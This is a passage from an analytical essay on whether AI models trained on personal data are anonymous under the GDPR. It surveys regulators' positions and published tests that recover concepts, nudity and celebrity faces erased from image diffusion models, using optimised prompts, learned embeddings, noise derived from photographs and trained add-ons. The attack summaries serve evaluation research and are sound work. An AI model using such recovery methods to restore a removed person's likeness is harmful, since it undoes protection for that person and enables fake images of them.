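In practice, an attacker can often tell a memorised fact from a guess. As in Staufer's test, a memorised fact tends to come back with a high probability however the question is worded, while a guess is more likely to change. Anyone can read the probabilities from a model with open weights. A website that returns only text hides them, but the attacker can still ask the question in ten different ways and compare the answers. If the model gets three facts right that Mara's former partner already knows, he also has good reason to believe a fourth. A developer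 who relies on the salary example should therefore have to show that the model's correct answers look just like its wrong ones.

### Singling out as a mathematical test

Isolation can be applied to a model if the assessor looks for the isolated person in the training data instead of the weights. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, defined such an attack, which they called predicate singling out. The attacker studies what the publisher released, which can be a model or take any other form, and writes a description, or predicate, that is true or false of any given person. The attacker isolates someone if exactly one person in the original data fits the description.

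Isolating someone by luck is surprisingly easy. Take 365 people chosen at random. An attacker who has seen no data at all can write "born on 15 March", and the probability that this fits exactly one of them is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

Isolation therefore has to be compared with chance. If a share w of the population fits a description, the probability that it fits exactly one of n random people is n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1). For "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist", w might be one in ten million, so the probability for 365 people is about 0.004%. An attacker who wrote descriptions this specific and isolated somebody 10% of the time must have learned something from the release. A method of releasing data is secure if no attacker can isolate people significantly more often than chance would allow.

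The language model allows isolation if someone can use it to write a description that fits exactly one person in the training data and is too specific to do so by luck. The passage about the runner in the planning dispute would be strong evidence of this. An assessor could use the idea, but the proofs would not apply, because they assume a table with one row per person, drawn independently from a population, and web pages do not meet those assumptions.

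Cohen and Nissim used their definition to show that k-anonymity, the standard that EdX had used, does not prevent singling out. Suppose k is 5 and the file shows five women with the same range of birth years, the same district and many other details in common. The software keeps these details as precise as it can so that the file stays useful, and hardly anyone else in the population fits them all. The attacker then adds a condition that about one person in five meets, such as a birthday in a particular period of 73 days. The probability that exactly one of the five women meets it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For larger groups, with a condition that one person in k meets, the probability falls towards 37% but never below. A description this specific would almost never isolate anyone by chance alone. Cohen later found more powerful attacks of this type on k-anonymity software that hides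 no more than it has to.

This contradicts the Working Party, which concluded that singling out was no longer a risk with k-anonymity. Cohen and Nissim say that, as far as they know, the Working Party had no mathematical analysis to support its ratings. Yet the EDPB doesn't expect organisations that assessed their data under the 2014 Opinion to reassess it.

The proof is sound, but its practical importance is less clear. The attacker in the example has a description that probably fits one woman or none, but still does not know who she is. The EDPB asks whether somebody could distinguish a person *and* treat her differently, and a description alone may not be enough for that. digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, likewise warns against assuming that singling out settles the matter. Cohen and Nissim answer that isolating a record can be a step towards linking it with other data or targeting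 the person.

Their result about repeated questions matters more for models. A single exact count, such as how many people in the data were born on 15 March, is secure by their definition. But an attacker can then ask how many of those people are vegan, how many speak Dutch, and so on. If only one person has that birthday, each answer is 0 or 1 and reveals one more fact about them. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of people, and refusing to publish small counts does not prevent the attack. Someone can ask a language model thousands of questions, so a tester who judges each answer separately could pass a model whose answers together describe exactly one person.

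### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. A method is (ε,δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set T of possible results,

Pr[result from D is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in T] + δ

The inequality has the same form as the one for unlearning, but it involves no removal step and holds in advance for everyone in the data. The developer satisfies it by limiting how far any one example can move the model's weights during training and by adding random noise.

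This is a guarantee about the EDPB's comparison. Suppose 6% of models trained without Mara would name her real employer. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, at most 6.6% of models trained with her data would do so. If ε is 1, the limit is about 16%. If ε is 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the formula sets no limit in this case. A developer who advertises differential privacy without stating ε has therefore guaranteed very little.

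Cohen and Nissim proved that differential privacy, with suitably small ε and δ, prevents predicate singling out. An attacker who singles someone out has found a description that fits the dataset much better than it fits the wider population, and a differentially private result cannot depend that closely on its dataset. The Working Party was more cautious, saying only that singling out "may not" remain a risk. It was thinking of a database that answers queries, where each answer uses the data again and the small leaks add up. Prompting a finished model does not use the training data again, so the guarantee holds for any number of prompts. The guarantee does weaken if the developer trains several models on the same data, because their ε values add up.

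*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes security against predicate singling out and differential privacy as limits from opposite sides. The first is necessary for privacy but deliberately not sufficient, while the second protects against a very strong attacker. A model that allows predicate singling out should not get a certificate, but preventing it meets only a minimum requirement.

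Differential privacy has two practical problems for Mara. The first is that a developer would probably start with a guarantee that protects each photograph separately. With ε = 0.1 per photograph, her 40 photographs together have an ε of 4, which allows a probability to rise by a factor of about 55. To protect her as a person, the developer has to know which photographs show her. The second problem is that the developer has to train the model with differential privacy from the beginning, so the method does not help with a model that already exists.

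Acs and colleagues offered differential testing as a more practical option when differential privacy would make the data much less useful, though they acknowledge that it is strictly weaker. A pass applies to one dataset, one attribute and one prediction method, and an attacker with a better method might still succeed. Someone might also learn that a person was *not* in the data.

### Anonymous without being removed, and removed without being anonymous

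Using the anonymity test to certify removal assumes that if a model is anonymous with respect to Mara, she has been removed from it. Whether this is true depends on what "removed" means.

Suppose a race organiser publishes the average time of 10,000 runners, which is 50 minutes. Mara took 59 minutes, which raised the average by about a twentieth of a second. Nobody can work out her time from the average unless they know nearly everything about the other 9,999, so the average is anonymous even though it includes her time. Similarly, if a model is trained on her photographs with strong differential privacy, the photographs influence the weights, but nobody can recover anything about her from the model. The model might pass all three criteria, but the claim *never used* would still be false.

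The Working Party wrote in 2014 that the outcome of anonymisation should be as permanent as erasure, meaning that nobody should be able to process the result as personal data. A model could meet this standard even if the data had influenced it. The EDPB now says that anonymisation does not require deleting the original data, and that its draft does not cover laws that do require deletion. If Mara objects to the developer having used her photographs at all, a finding of anonymity does not resolve her objection.

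No Inference may not fully answer Mara's objection to new pictures either, because it is about what people can learn, and much of the harm to her comes from the pictures they can make. Her former partner already knows what she looks like, so he learns nothing new from a model that draws her face, but he can use it to make pictures of her doing things she never did. An assessor could still fail the model because a stranger would learn what she looks like. A removal test should count a recognisable picture of her as a failure no matter who asked for it.

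Suppose the developer finds and deletes everything about Mara, then retrains the language model. A stranger asks where Mara works, mentioning her small port town, and the model correctly answers that she works for the harbour authority, because a third of the town does. The stranger has learned where she works even though her data was completely removed. This could count as a successful inference under the 2014 definition, but it does not under the 2026 draft, because the retrained model is A(D′) and its answer cannot depend on her data.

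The draft therefore resolves most of the conflict in this direction, but only if the deletion was complete. In the earlier example, the model retrained without the forget set still assigned a 40% probability to her real employer, because it had learned from the colleague's blog post. It therefore failed the anonymity test even though the developer had removed everything it intended to remove.

A correct guess about Mara can harm her even when it comes from a fully retrained model. Acs and colleagues concede that conclusions drawn from a group can be harmful and recommend that an ethics committee review a dataset before its release. The EDPB treats the inferred statement as personal data, so a company that records Mara's employer based on the model's guess has to follow the GDPR, whatever the model's status. The developer could prevent such guesses only by reducing the information about the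 town in the model or making it refuse to answer, and neither would remove any more of Mara's data.

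## When regulators accept that a model is anonymous

For AI models, the EDPB's 2026 draft refers readers to the Board's earlier *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish data protection authority asked for the opinion in September 2024, when national regulators had no common position on whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The Board answered in December that such a model is not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. If the developer claimed that its image model was anonymous and Mara complained, her regulator would start from this opinion.

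### Two ways of getting data out

The Board's concern is that information from the training data may be "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, so that someone can still get it out. A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used:

1. the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, with little or no prompting
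2. the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The first likelihood, direct extraction, concerns people who have the weights, such as the developer's engineers, a thief or anyone who downloads an open model. The second, extraction through queries, also covers a customer who asks for a runner in a red jacket and gets the face of Mara, whom he has never heard of. An output filter can reduce only the second likelihood, and the Board notes that such measures may do nothing about direct extraction. Resistance to queries therefore supports the claim *no longer shows*, while resistance to direct extraction bears on *no longer holds*. The opinion does not require *never used*, since a model can pass even if the developer trained it on Mara's photographs.

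Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data was used in training. The Board's rule for datasets therefore also applies to models, and memorising one person's data is enough to make the whole model personal data.

The opinion handles lucky guesses less carefully than the 2026 draft does. Its test is whether outputs relate to people in the training data, regardless of whether the model learned the information from those people's data. Read literally, a correct guess that Mara works for the harbour authority counts against the model, even if the model learned only that a third of her town works there. Under the 2026 draft, that guess would not count against the model. This is more sensible, but someone then has to show that the guess did not rely on data about her.

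### Models built to imitate someone

The Board says that a model designed to provide personal data about people in its training data cannot be anonymous, so no test is needed. The Board's examples include a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic that voice, and a model designed to answer questions about particular people with personal data from its training.

The same reasoning would cover a model fine-tuned on photographs of Mara to draw her face. Her former partner could make one from his own pictures of her, and it would not be anonymous even if the original model had never included her or its developer had thoroughly removed her. A finding about the original model therefore cannot extend to versions that other people train from it.

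### The evidence a regulator should ask for

The Board tells regulators to consider direct access to the model in every case, including when the public can reach it only through a website. Regulators can still accept different levels of testing for public and internal models, because anyone might attack a public model, by methods the developer cannot predict, whereas an internal model may be open only to a few employees. But they should also consider what would happen if the internal model leaked.

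The Board lists several attacks to test against, including membership inference, prompts that make a model repeat its training data, and model inversion, which infers training data from a model's responses. Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried.

Ideally, the regulator should also find the following in the developer's documents:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not making one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer
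- the measures taken during design to make identification less likely, including those for each source of training data, and the attackers the developer had in mind
- the measures taken at every later stage that reduced the personal data in the model or checked for it
- evidence that the model should resist attacks, including the ratio of training data to weights, current measures of re-identification risk, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results
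- what the developer told people in the data, and companies using the model, about the remaining risks.

No single piece of evidence can establish whether a model is anonymous. The ratio of training data to weights, for example, is only an average, so the model may still have memorised some pictures almost exactly.

The documents matter because the developer has to prove that the model is anonymous. If the regulator cannot confirm from the evidence that the developer's measures were effective, it may find the developer in breach of the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model. This helps Mara, who has neither the model's weights nor the skill to attack them.

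France's data protection authority, CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) begins with warning signs that a model may have memorised data about people. These include names or faces in the training data, rare or repeated examples, many weights relative to the amount of training data, and earlier successful attacks on similar models. Mara's captioned photographs would count as the first sign. Neither the absence of warning signs nor a quick test that extracts nothing proves that a model is safe.

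In most cases the developer then has to attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. When an attack works, the developer can stop and assume that all the training data is equally easy to extract, or keep testing to find out which kinds are. CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text, so the model is not anonymous. The hospital may still want to try harder attacks to learn whether the medical reports are at risk too, because they would need stronger protection.

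CNIL also allows a company to build an anonymous service around a model that is not anonymous. Users, even malicious ones, must not be able to access or recover the model by reasonable means, and the company must always test the complete service against attacks. If the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, use of the service may fall outside the GDPR, but the GDPR still applies to the model.

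CNIL recommends that developers regularly check whether their model can still be considered anonymous. If someone later extracts personal data from it, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours. The developer is not necessarily at fault if its assessment was sufficient and well documented and an unforeseeable technical advance made the attack possible. Depending on how serious the incident is, CNIL may still require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

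### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the Board's opinion, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) had taken a very different position, arguing in the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not store personal data at all.

Its main argument concerns tokens, the pieces into which software splits text before a model processes it. In the paper's example, the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. Even if "ller" often follows "Mü", HmbBfDI regards this as a pattern of the language, not information about Mia Müller. It contrasts tokens with the identifiers in the EU Court of Justice's cases, such as vehicle numbers, which are meant to point to a particular person or object. On this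 view, neither tokens nor the links between them relate to anyone, so the assessor doesn't have to ask who could identify Mia Müller.

HmbBfDI also doubts that extraction attacks prove otherwise. A model's output may match the training data by coincidence, and to rule this out an attacker needs time, expertise and the training data, which developers rarely publish. HmbBfDI considers this effort probably disproportionate, and possibly illegal under German law if the attacker breaks through protective measures. It mentions an attack that reportedly cost $200 but objects that this figure covers only the 25 million queries, not the researchers' work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

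Denmark's regulator took a similar position in October 2023. HmbBfDI reports that the Danish regulator compared a model to a statistical report, which results from processing personal data but contains only aggregated conclusions.

The token argument would also imply that ordinary text files cannot be personal data. A computer stores a text file as small units that individually contain no information about Mara, yet a file containing her employment record is plainly personal data. In reply to a related comparison with encrypted files, HmbBfDI correctly says that no key can restore a model's complete training data. But Mara is harmed if the model reliably gives just the few facts that came from her dozen pages. The Board likewise says that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection.

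The argument about effort is stronger, but it depends on the attacker and weakens as tools improve. Researchers need the training data to prove that a model has copied from it. But Mara's former partner can check many answers against what he already knows, and a coding agent can run the attack for him. HmbBfDI is right that a plausible answer does not prove memorisation, so the EDPB's later comparison with a model trained without the person is useful. However, HmbBfDI's paper covers only language models, and its point about tokens does little to show that an image model that draws Mara's face has stored nothing about her.

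The disagreement affects companies that use other people's models. Under HmbBfDI's view, storing a language model on a server raises no data protection issue, and unlawful training by the developer doesn't make later use of the model unlawful. *Do LLMs store personal data?* (Moerel and Storm, 2024) discusses these consequences of the Hamburg and Danish positions. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* contrasts the Hamburg paper with the view that, if anyone could extract personal data from a model, a company must investigate the model's training before using it. It warns that this would take considerable effort.

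The Board says the company building an advertising tool should check appropriately whether the developer trained the model lawfully, and more thoroughly when the risk is higher. But if the developer has demonstrably made the model anonymous, earlier unlawful training should not affect its later operation. The Board and HmbBfDI therefore agree about the result for a truly anonymous model, but disagree about whether the developer must first prove the anonymity. Regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of the Board's opinion, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the Hamburg paper alone.

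### France, Britain and California

CNIL (2025) stated that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise it. CNIL considers this generally true of large language models trained on public sources. These models can provide information about people, especially public figures.

The British regulator, the ICO, has been more tentative. Its *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* presented its "emerging thinking" on people's rights over generative models. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO looks at individuals’ rights in GenAI*, the ICO described models as retaining imprints of their training data but was still gathering information on how erasure would work in practice. The campaign group Privacy International was much more critical. Its *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* argued that the major models cannot uphold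 people's rights and that developers should not rely on untested technology to do so.

The ICO left its position largely unchanged after the consultation, but it limited how far developers can rely on Article 11 and on licences. Article 11 relaxes some duties for an organisation that cannot tell which data belongs to the person making a request. In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO warns developers not to treat it as a way to avoid their obligations. Under the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), developers that use licences to control how others use their models must show that the terms contain effective data protection requirements and that users meet them. More detailed rules may follow. ICO (2026) announced work on a code of practice for AI during 2026/27, and Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an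 AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the code as still in preparation in August.

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) warned that the Hamburg view could divide Europe from the United States, but the Board's opinion has since brought the two closer.

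A Californian in Mara's position might still gain little from AB 1008. The state's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, and the law excludes much publicly available information. Photographs copied from a running club's website could fall outside the right for either reason, even if a model trained on them can output her face.

### Anonymity as an answer to an erasure request

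The right to erasure in Article 17 requires one of six grounds, such as unlawful processing or a successful objection, and has five exceptions, including freedom of expression and some scientific research. Even if Mara has a valid ground and no exception applies, the developer might answer that it has made her data anonymous and has nothing left to erase.

Many organisations already respond to erasure requests for ordinary records by anonymising the data instead of deleting it, often because they want to keep it for statistics. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports this finding from 32 data protection authorities, whose questionnaire on erasure requests was answered by 764 organisations. Some organisations only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. An organisation's size did not reliably predict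 the quality of its anonymisation, since some medium-sized organisations used strong methods and some large ones used weak masking.

The authorities criticised poor anonymisation, but they did not reject anonymisation as a response to erasure requests. This fits the GDPR, which does not apply to anonymous data. As a counterargument, the report cites *Nowak*, a 2017 judgment in which the Court of Justice described the erasure of examination scripts as their destruction. The EDPB did not settle the matter in its 2026 draft, where it declined to interpret erasure duties (paragraph 10). It said only that anonymising a copy while keeping the original does not help an organisation comply with the GDPR's limit on how long it may store data.

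Even if the model is anonymous, the 40 photographs on the developer's disks remain personal data until the developer deletes or properly anonymises them. Keeping them may also undermine the claim that the model is anonymous, because the developer could use the captioned photographs to recognise Mara in the model's output.

For the model itself, anonymity seems a good legal answer. Article 17 covers personal data concerning the person who makes the request. If nobody can obtain anything about Mara from the weights by reasonable means, they contain no such data to erase, even if the model has memorised somebody else. Answering her request therefore requires a narrower finding than the one in Opinion 28/2024, under which the likelihoods must be insignificant for everyone. This argument rests on the definitions, and the Board has not endorsed it for models.

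Anonymity is also less final than deletion. If a new attack makes it possible to extract Mara's face, the model will again contain personal data about her, and the developer will have to deal with her request after all. A new attack on the model cannot restore the original file of a photograph once the developer has destroyed every copy.

### Whether the right reaches the weights

Even if the model is not anonymous with respect to Mara, the developer may deny that Article 17 applies to the weights. HmbBfDI would support the developer, since in its view people can demand erasure of an AI system's inputs and outputs but not of anything in the model. Erasing inputs and outputs would resolve some complaints. For instance, if a chatbot found Mara's employer through a web search and not in its weights, retraining would not help.

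The case for including the weights is that a developer could otherwise copy personal data into a model, delete the source and keep the benefit. The Board recognises that people can request deletion of unlawfully processed data under Article 17, and that regulators can order it without a request. Regulators may order a developer to erase part of a training dataset or, if that is impossible and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset, the model or both. They can consider whether retraining would be enough.

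But proportionality can greatly limit the right in practice. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) applies people's rights to models that are not anonymous, then weighs the harm to the person against the cost and difficulty for the developer. In one example, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model that correctly describes public figures' roles. The developer can in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the amount of a claimant's settlement, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

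Mara's case is closer to the claimant's because she is a private person and fake pictures could seriously harm her. But CNIL considers cost in her case too, so she might not get a retrained model soon. CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy and lets a developer handle many requests in one run. If the next run is more than three months away, the developer can use filters in the meantime, provided they work and users cannot bypass them. If retraining remains disproportionate, she may get only a filter.

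The coordinated report describes a similar compromise for back-ups. An organisation may have good reasons not to alter a back-up copy, but it should record erasure requests and reapply them if it restores the data. The comparison is limited because a back-up normally sits unused, while people use the model every day.

CNIL prefers filters that apply to everyone over a blacklist of people who have complained, which can reveal who is on it. For the image model, a general rule might block recognisable pictures of any private person, but a rule that broad might also block many harmless pictures.

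Before any of this, someone has to show that the model holds data about Mara. CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about a person without that person's help. It suggests that the person supply prompts that reveal the data, and that the developer also try its own prompts. The Board similarly proposes that people explain how to reproduce a leak so that the developer can try unlearning methods against it. However, a model that no longer reveals Mara's data when given her prompt may still reveal it when given her former partner's.

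The Board mentions training methods that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" as possible voluntary safeguards, but does not say that they satisfy Article 17. CNIL expects the answer to change with the technology and warns developers that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse today. Better unlearning methods would therefore weaken the argument that removing Mara costs too much.

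Enforcement against ordinary record-keepers offers little guidance on how a regulator would check such a removal. In the cases described in the coordinated report, Finland fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data too long, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Netherlands fined another company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests, and Malta ordered an insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quotation. A regulator can check compliance in cases like these by looking for the records, but it would have to rely on attacks to check whether Mara is gone from a model.

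## Extraction tests on image models after concept removal

An extraction test is an attempt to make a model produce something it is supposed to have lost. Researchers have run such tests on image models after removing objects, painting styles, nudity and celebrities. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of attempts that succeed. Most removal methods do well against ordinary prompts but much worse when the tester has more access to the model. However, many of the strongest tests supply some of the missing information themselves, so a recovered picture does not always prove that the model had retained the concept.

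### Four levels of access

With ordinary prompts, a tester types what any customer might type, such as "Mara running by a harbour".

In an optimised-prompt test, software searches for wording that brings the removed concept back. The wording may make no sense to a human reader. Some of these programs need the target model's weights, while others find the wording on a different model and then try it on the target.

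A tester may also be able to supply pictures. Many image services let customers upload a photograph and have the model change or complete part of it. A tester with more control over generation can replace the random noise from which a picture normally starts with noise calculated from a real photograph.

A tester who has the model's weights has the most access. They can search for an embedding that no words would produce, change the network's internal values while it generates an image, or train the model further. A common way to find an embedding is textual inversion, which people also use to add their own subjects to a model from a few reference pictures.

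Mara's former partner can type prompts into any public service, and he already has the photographs that the picture and embedding tests require.

### M-ErasureBench

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared three removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD fine-tunes the model away from a text description, and UCE rewrites the link between a word and the picture. Receler uses adversarial training, which searches during removal for prompts that bring the concept back, so that the method can suppress those too.

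The researchers removed ten everyday things, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They prompted for each one using five plain phrasings with 30 random starting points, and used an object detector to count the pictures that contained it. The original model drew the requested thing 96.1% of the time. The table shows how often it appeared after removal.

| What the tester supplied | ESD | UCE | Receler |
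|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Optimised prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embeddings learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embeddings learned on the cleaned model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise calculated with the original model, no prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Noise calculated with the cleaned model, no prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

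Receler's training made it resistant to optimised prompts, but protected it only partly against embeddings and hardly at all against calculated noise. UCE did badly whenever there was no prompt, probably because it changes only how words affect the picture, and a test without words mostly bypasses that change.

A tester without the cleaned weights can still often recover the removed concept from some models. Embeddings learned on the original model worked less well, but when the researchers slightly altered the reference pictures first, the success rate rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE. It barely rose for Receler.

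Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the connection between text and image without fully removing the concept. That is plausible for ESD and UCE, but the noise test alone can't establish it. They acknowledge that the calculated noise still carries information about the concept in the reference picture. A capable model might rebuild a photograph of Mara from such noise even if it had never been trained on her. The benchmark compares cleaned models with the original, not with a model trained without aeroplanes, so it can't show how much of each recovered aeroplane came from the weights.

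The averages also combine very different results. With plain prompts, the ESD models still drew birds 10% of the time and cars 59% of the time.

The researchers also propose a fix, a module that works partway through the generation of each picture. It finds the region associated with the removed concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the hardest test, this reduced the rate to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. These are large improvements, but the module, like an output filter, does not change the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

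### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

To find out which methods only steer a model away from a concept and which destroy it, as *no longer holds* requires, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* put seven methods through four kinds of probe, using ten objects and three painters' styles:

- searching for prompts or embeddings that bring the concept back
- giving visual context, either a picture with a hole to fill or a half-made picture to finish
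- adding extra noise at every step, so that the model explores a wider range of pictures
- tracking what the model draws in place of the concept as the removal gets stronger.

UCE models produced the removed concept in 4.4% of pictures with plain prompts and in 71.2% with learned embeddings. The rate rose from 3.6% to 65.9% for the version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention weights, and from 1.0% to 31.8% for the version that changes the other weights. It stayed at 0.6% for gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. It reached only 6.3% for STEREO, which first searches for inputs that recover the concept and then uses them when removing it.

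The two resistant methods damaged pictures of unrelated subjects more than UCE did. A classifier recognised these subjects in 75.0% of pictures from the UCE models, but in only 52.2% after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO. If the developer removed Mara with either resistant method, even customers who had never heard of her would probably notice that pictures of other subjects had got worse.

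Giving the models visual context revealed weaknesses that searching for inputs had missed. When the original model ran the first 10 of 50 generation steps and the cleaned model ran the rest, the concept appeared in 21.2% of images from models cleaned with STEREO, 62.1% with UCE and 3.2% with gradient ascent. A model cleaned with another method had resisted learned embeddings but still recognisably filled in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Adding extra noise rarely recovered concepts removed with gradient ascent or STEREO, but in some individual cases it recovered a church after optimised prompts and embeddings had both failed.

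The fourth probe also supported the distinction between destruction and avoidance. As removal got stronger, gradient ascent tended to replace the concept with one consistent substitute, while ESD produced varied, unrelated pictures, as if there had been no prompt. The researchers accept that the distinction is not absolute, since some methods look like destruction under one probe and avoidance under another.

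For Mara, the most informative of these tests may be filling in a hidden part of an image. A tester could completely hide her face in a race photograph and ask the model to restore it. The rest of the photograph shows her jacket and the harbour but not her features, so a model that repeatedly produced her face would almost certainly have learned it in training. The tester would need to use several photographs to rule out a chance resemblance.

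In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of the original and cleaned models on paired prompts, such as one about a cat and the same one about a dog. They identified features that responded less after removal, then added a few dozen of them back while the cleaned model was generating images, without changing its weights or the prompt.

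Across six removal methods and 13 concepts, objects and nudity often returned. Bicycles reappeared in every test picture for four of the five methods used to remove them. Van Gogh's style returned in at most 15% of pictures and Pikachu in at most 25%, but Seurat's dotted style returned in more than half for every method tested. Adding randomly chosen features usually did almost nothing, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain why the concepts returned.

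But the added features come from the original model, and Shi and colleagues warn that the cleaned model may be assembling the concept from them. Likewise, a failure to recover a concept shows only that the features and strengths they tried did not recover it. None of the 13 concepts was a real person's face.

Before attacking a cleaned model, they also confirmed that the original model drew the concept when asked and that the cleaned one did not. Any test for Mara should include this check, which would show whether the original model could draw her from her name at all.

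### Celebrities in newer models

Most of this research used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Flux is a newer type of model, called a rectified-flow model, which learns a more direct path from noise to picture. Its text encoder also represents whole sentences more than single words.

In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that some older attacks transfer poorly to Flux. One program for finding prompts had no effect on a removal method designed for Flux. Nudity appeared in 29.4% of pictures with or without the program. Flux is still vulnerable to optimised prompts, however. Another program, which uses the model's weights, raised the figure to 82.6%, though it took more than 20 minutes per prompt.

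The researchers' own attack trains a small add-on for the cleaned model. They tried it on 50 celebrities whom the same method had removed, and a recognition program identified the right person in 92.4% of cases. Other celebrities remained recognisable in 91.7% of cases, so the add-on had not simply broken the model. The add-on needs training only once per concept, and each picture then takes about half a minute.

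This is strong evidence that the method suppressed the model's ability to depict the celebrities but did not destroy it. It is weaker evidence about Mara, because the attack works by restoring the removed words' influence on the picture. That works well for someone whose name accompanied thousands of photographs but may do nothing for someone named in nine captions.

If a model's weights are open, then even after a woman's likeness has been removed, her former partner could still use his own photographs of her to train the model to generate her face. None of the removal methods tested here is claimed to prevent this.

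Some models can generate a person's face without a name, because they take a numerical description of the face as input. *PIU* (2026) calls the removal of people from such models largely unexplored, and proposes fine-tuning a small set of layers so that the model no longer generates a chosen person's face. Deleting Mara's photographs from the training data might achieve little here, since the input already describes her face.

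### Methods built to resist attack

Developers of newer removal methods can reasonably argue that the failures of ESD and UCE do not show that removal is impossible, because both were early methods with no special defence against attack. The newer methods usually build an attack into the removal process, as Receler and STEREO do.

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents an erasure method that takes four minutes per concept. After it was used to remove nudity, three kinds of optimised prompt recovered the concept in at most 15% of attempts. The same three attacks succeeded in 12.1%, 8.5% and 3.5% of attempts against the method in *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which caused only a small loss of image quality.

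Both results concern prompts. When Yin and colleagues tested their method with learned embeddings, the attack success rate rose to 59.9%, a weakness they acknowledge. The rate was 57.8% for an older robust method, AdvUnlearn, but only 5.6% for STEREO, which trains against embeddings of this kind. As with Receler, each method mainly resisted the kind of input it was trained against. *VisualErase* (2026) likewise argues that robust methods are still built around prompts and embeddings, while visual tests without any text can recover the removed concept.

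Some robust methods, including that of Yin and colleagues, change only the text encoder and leave the image-generating network untouched. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains the encoder until a second network can no longer tell prompts that contain the concept from similar harmless ones. This takes seconds, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared. Changing only the encoder could be an effective defence when the model runs on the developer's website. If the weights are open, however, a user could pair the unchanged network with an unmodified encoder, so these methods can support the claim that a model *no longer shows* a concept, but not that it *no longer holds* it.

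In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) excluded removable safeguards from their comparison for a similar reason. They found STEREO by far the most resistant to optimised prompts, which recovered nudity in 8% of attempts, compared with 92% for ESD and UCE. But STEREO also changed unrelated pictures much more. On a measure of that change, where lower is better, it scored 139, compared with 4 for UCE and 1.4 for the researchers' own method. Optimised prompts still succeeded against their method in 83% of attempts.

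Other researchers disagree about how well STEREO works and how much it harms image quality. Using the same prompt attack, Chatthee and colleagues measured a failure rate of 8%, Li and colleagues 14%, and Yin and colleagues 31%. Li's and Yin's groups also found only modest damage to image quality. AdvUnlearn's results varied even more, from 21% to 65%, partly because Li and colleagues tested a version that changes the image-generating network instead of the text encoder. A certificate that gave only a method's name and a percentage would therefore be almost meaningless. It would also need to specify the model version, prompts, detector and attack settings.

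Even a carefully specified list of prompts goes out of date. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that fixed prompt sets can overestimate how robust the removal is, because models still generate removed concepts when prompted with indirect descriptions and unusual combinations.

Removing one person can also damage the model's pictures of others. Chatthee and colleagues observe that existing methods preserve general subjects fairly well but preserve close neighbours of the target less well, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama. Mara's closest neighbour might be her sister, who did not ask for any removal. Their method reduces this damage across four celebrities, and a small trial suggests that it can work on Flux. In that trial, ESD removed all three targets but greatly changed other pictures, while UCE left the targets recognisable in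 a third of its pictures.

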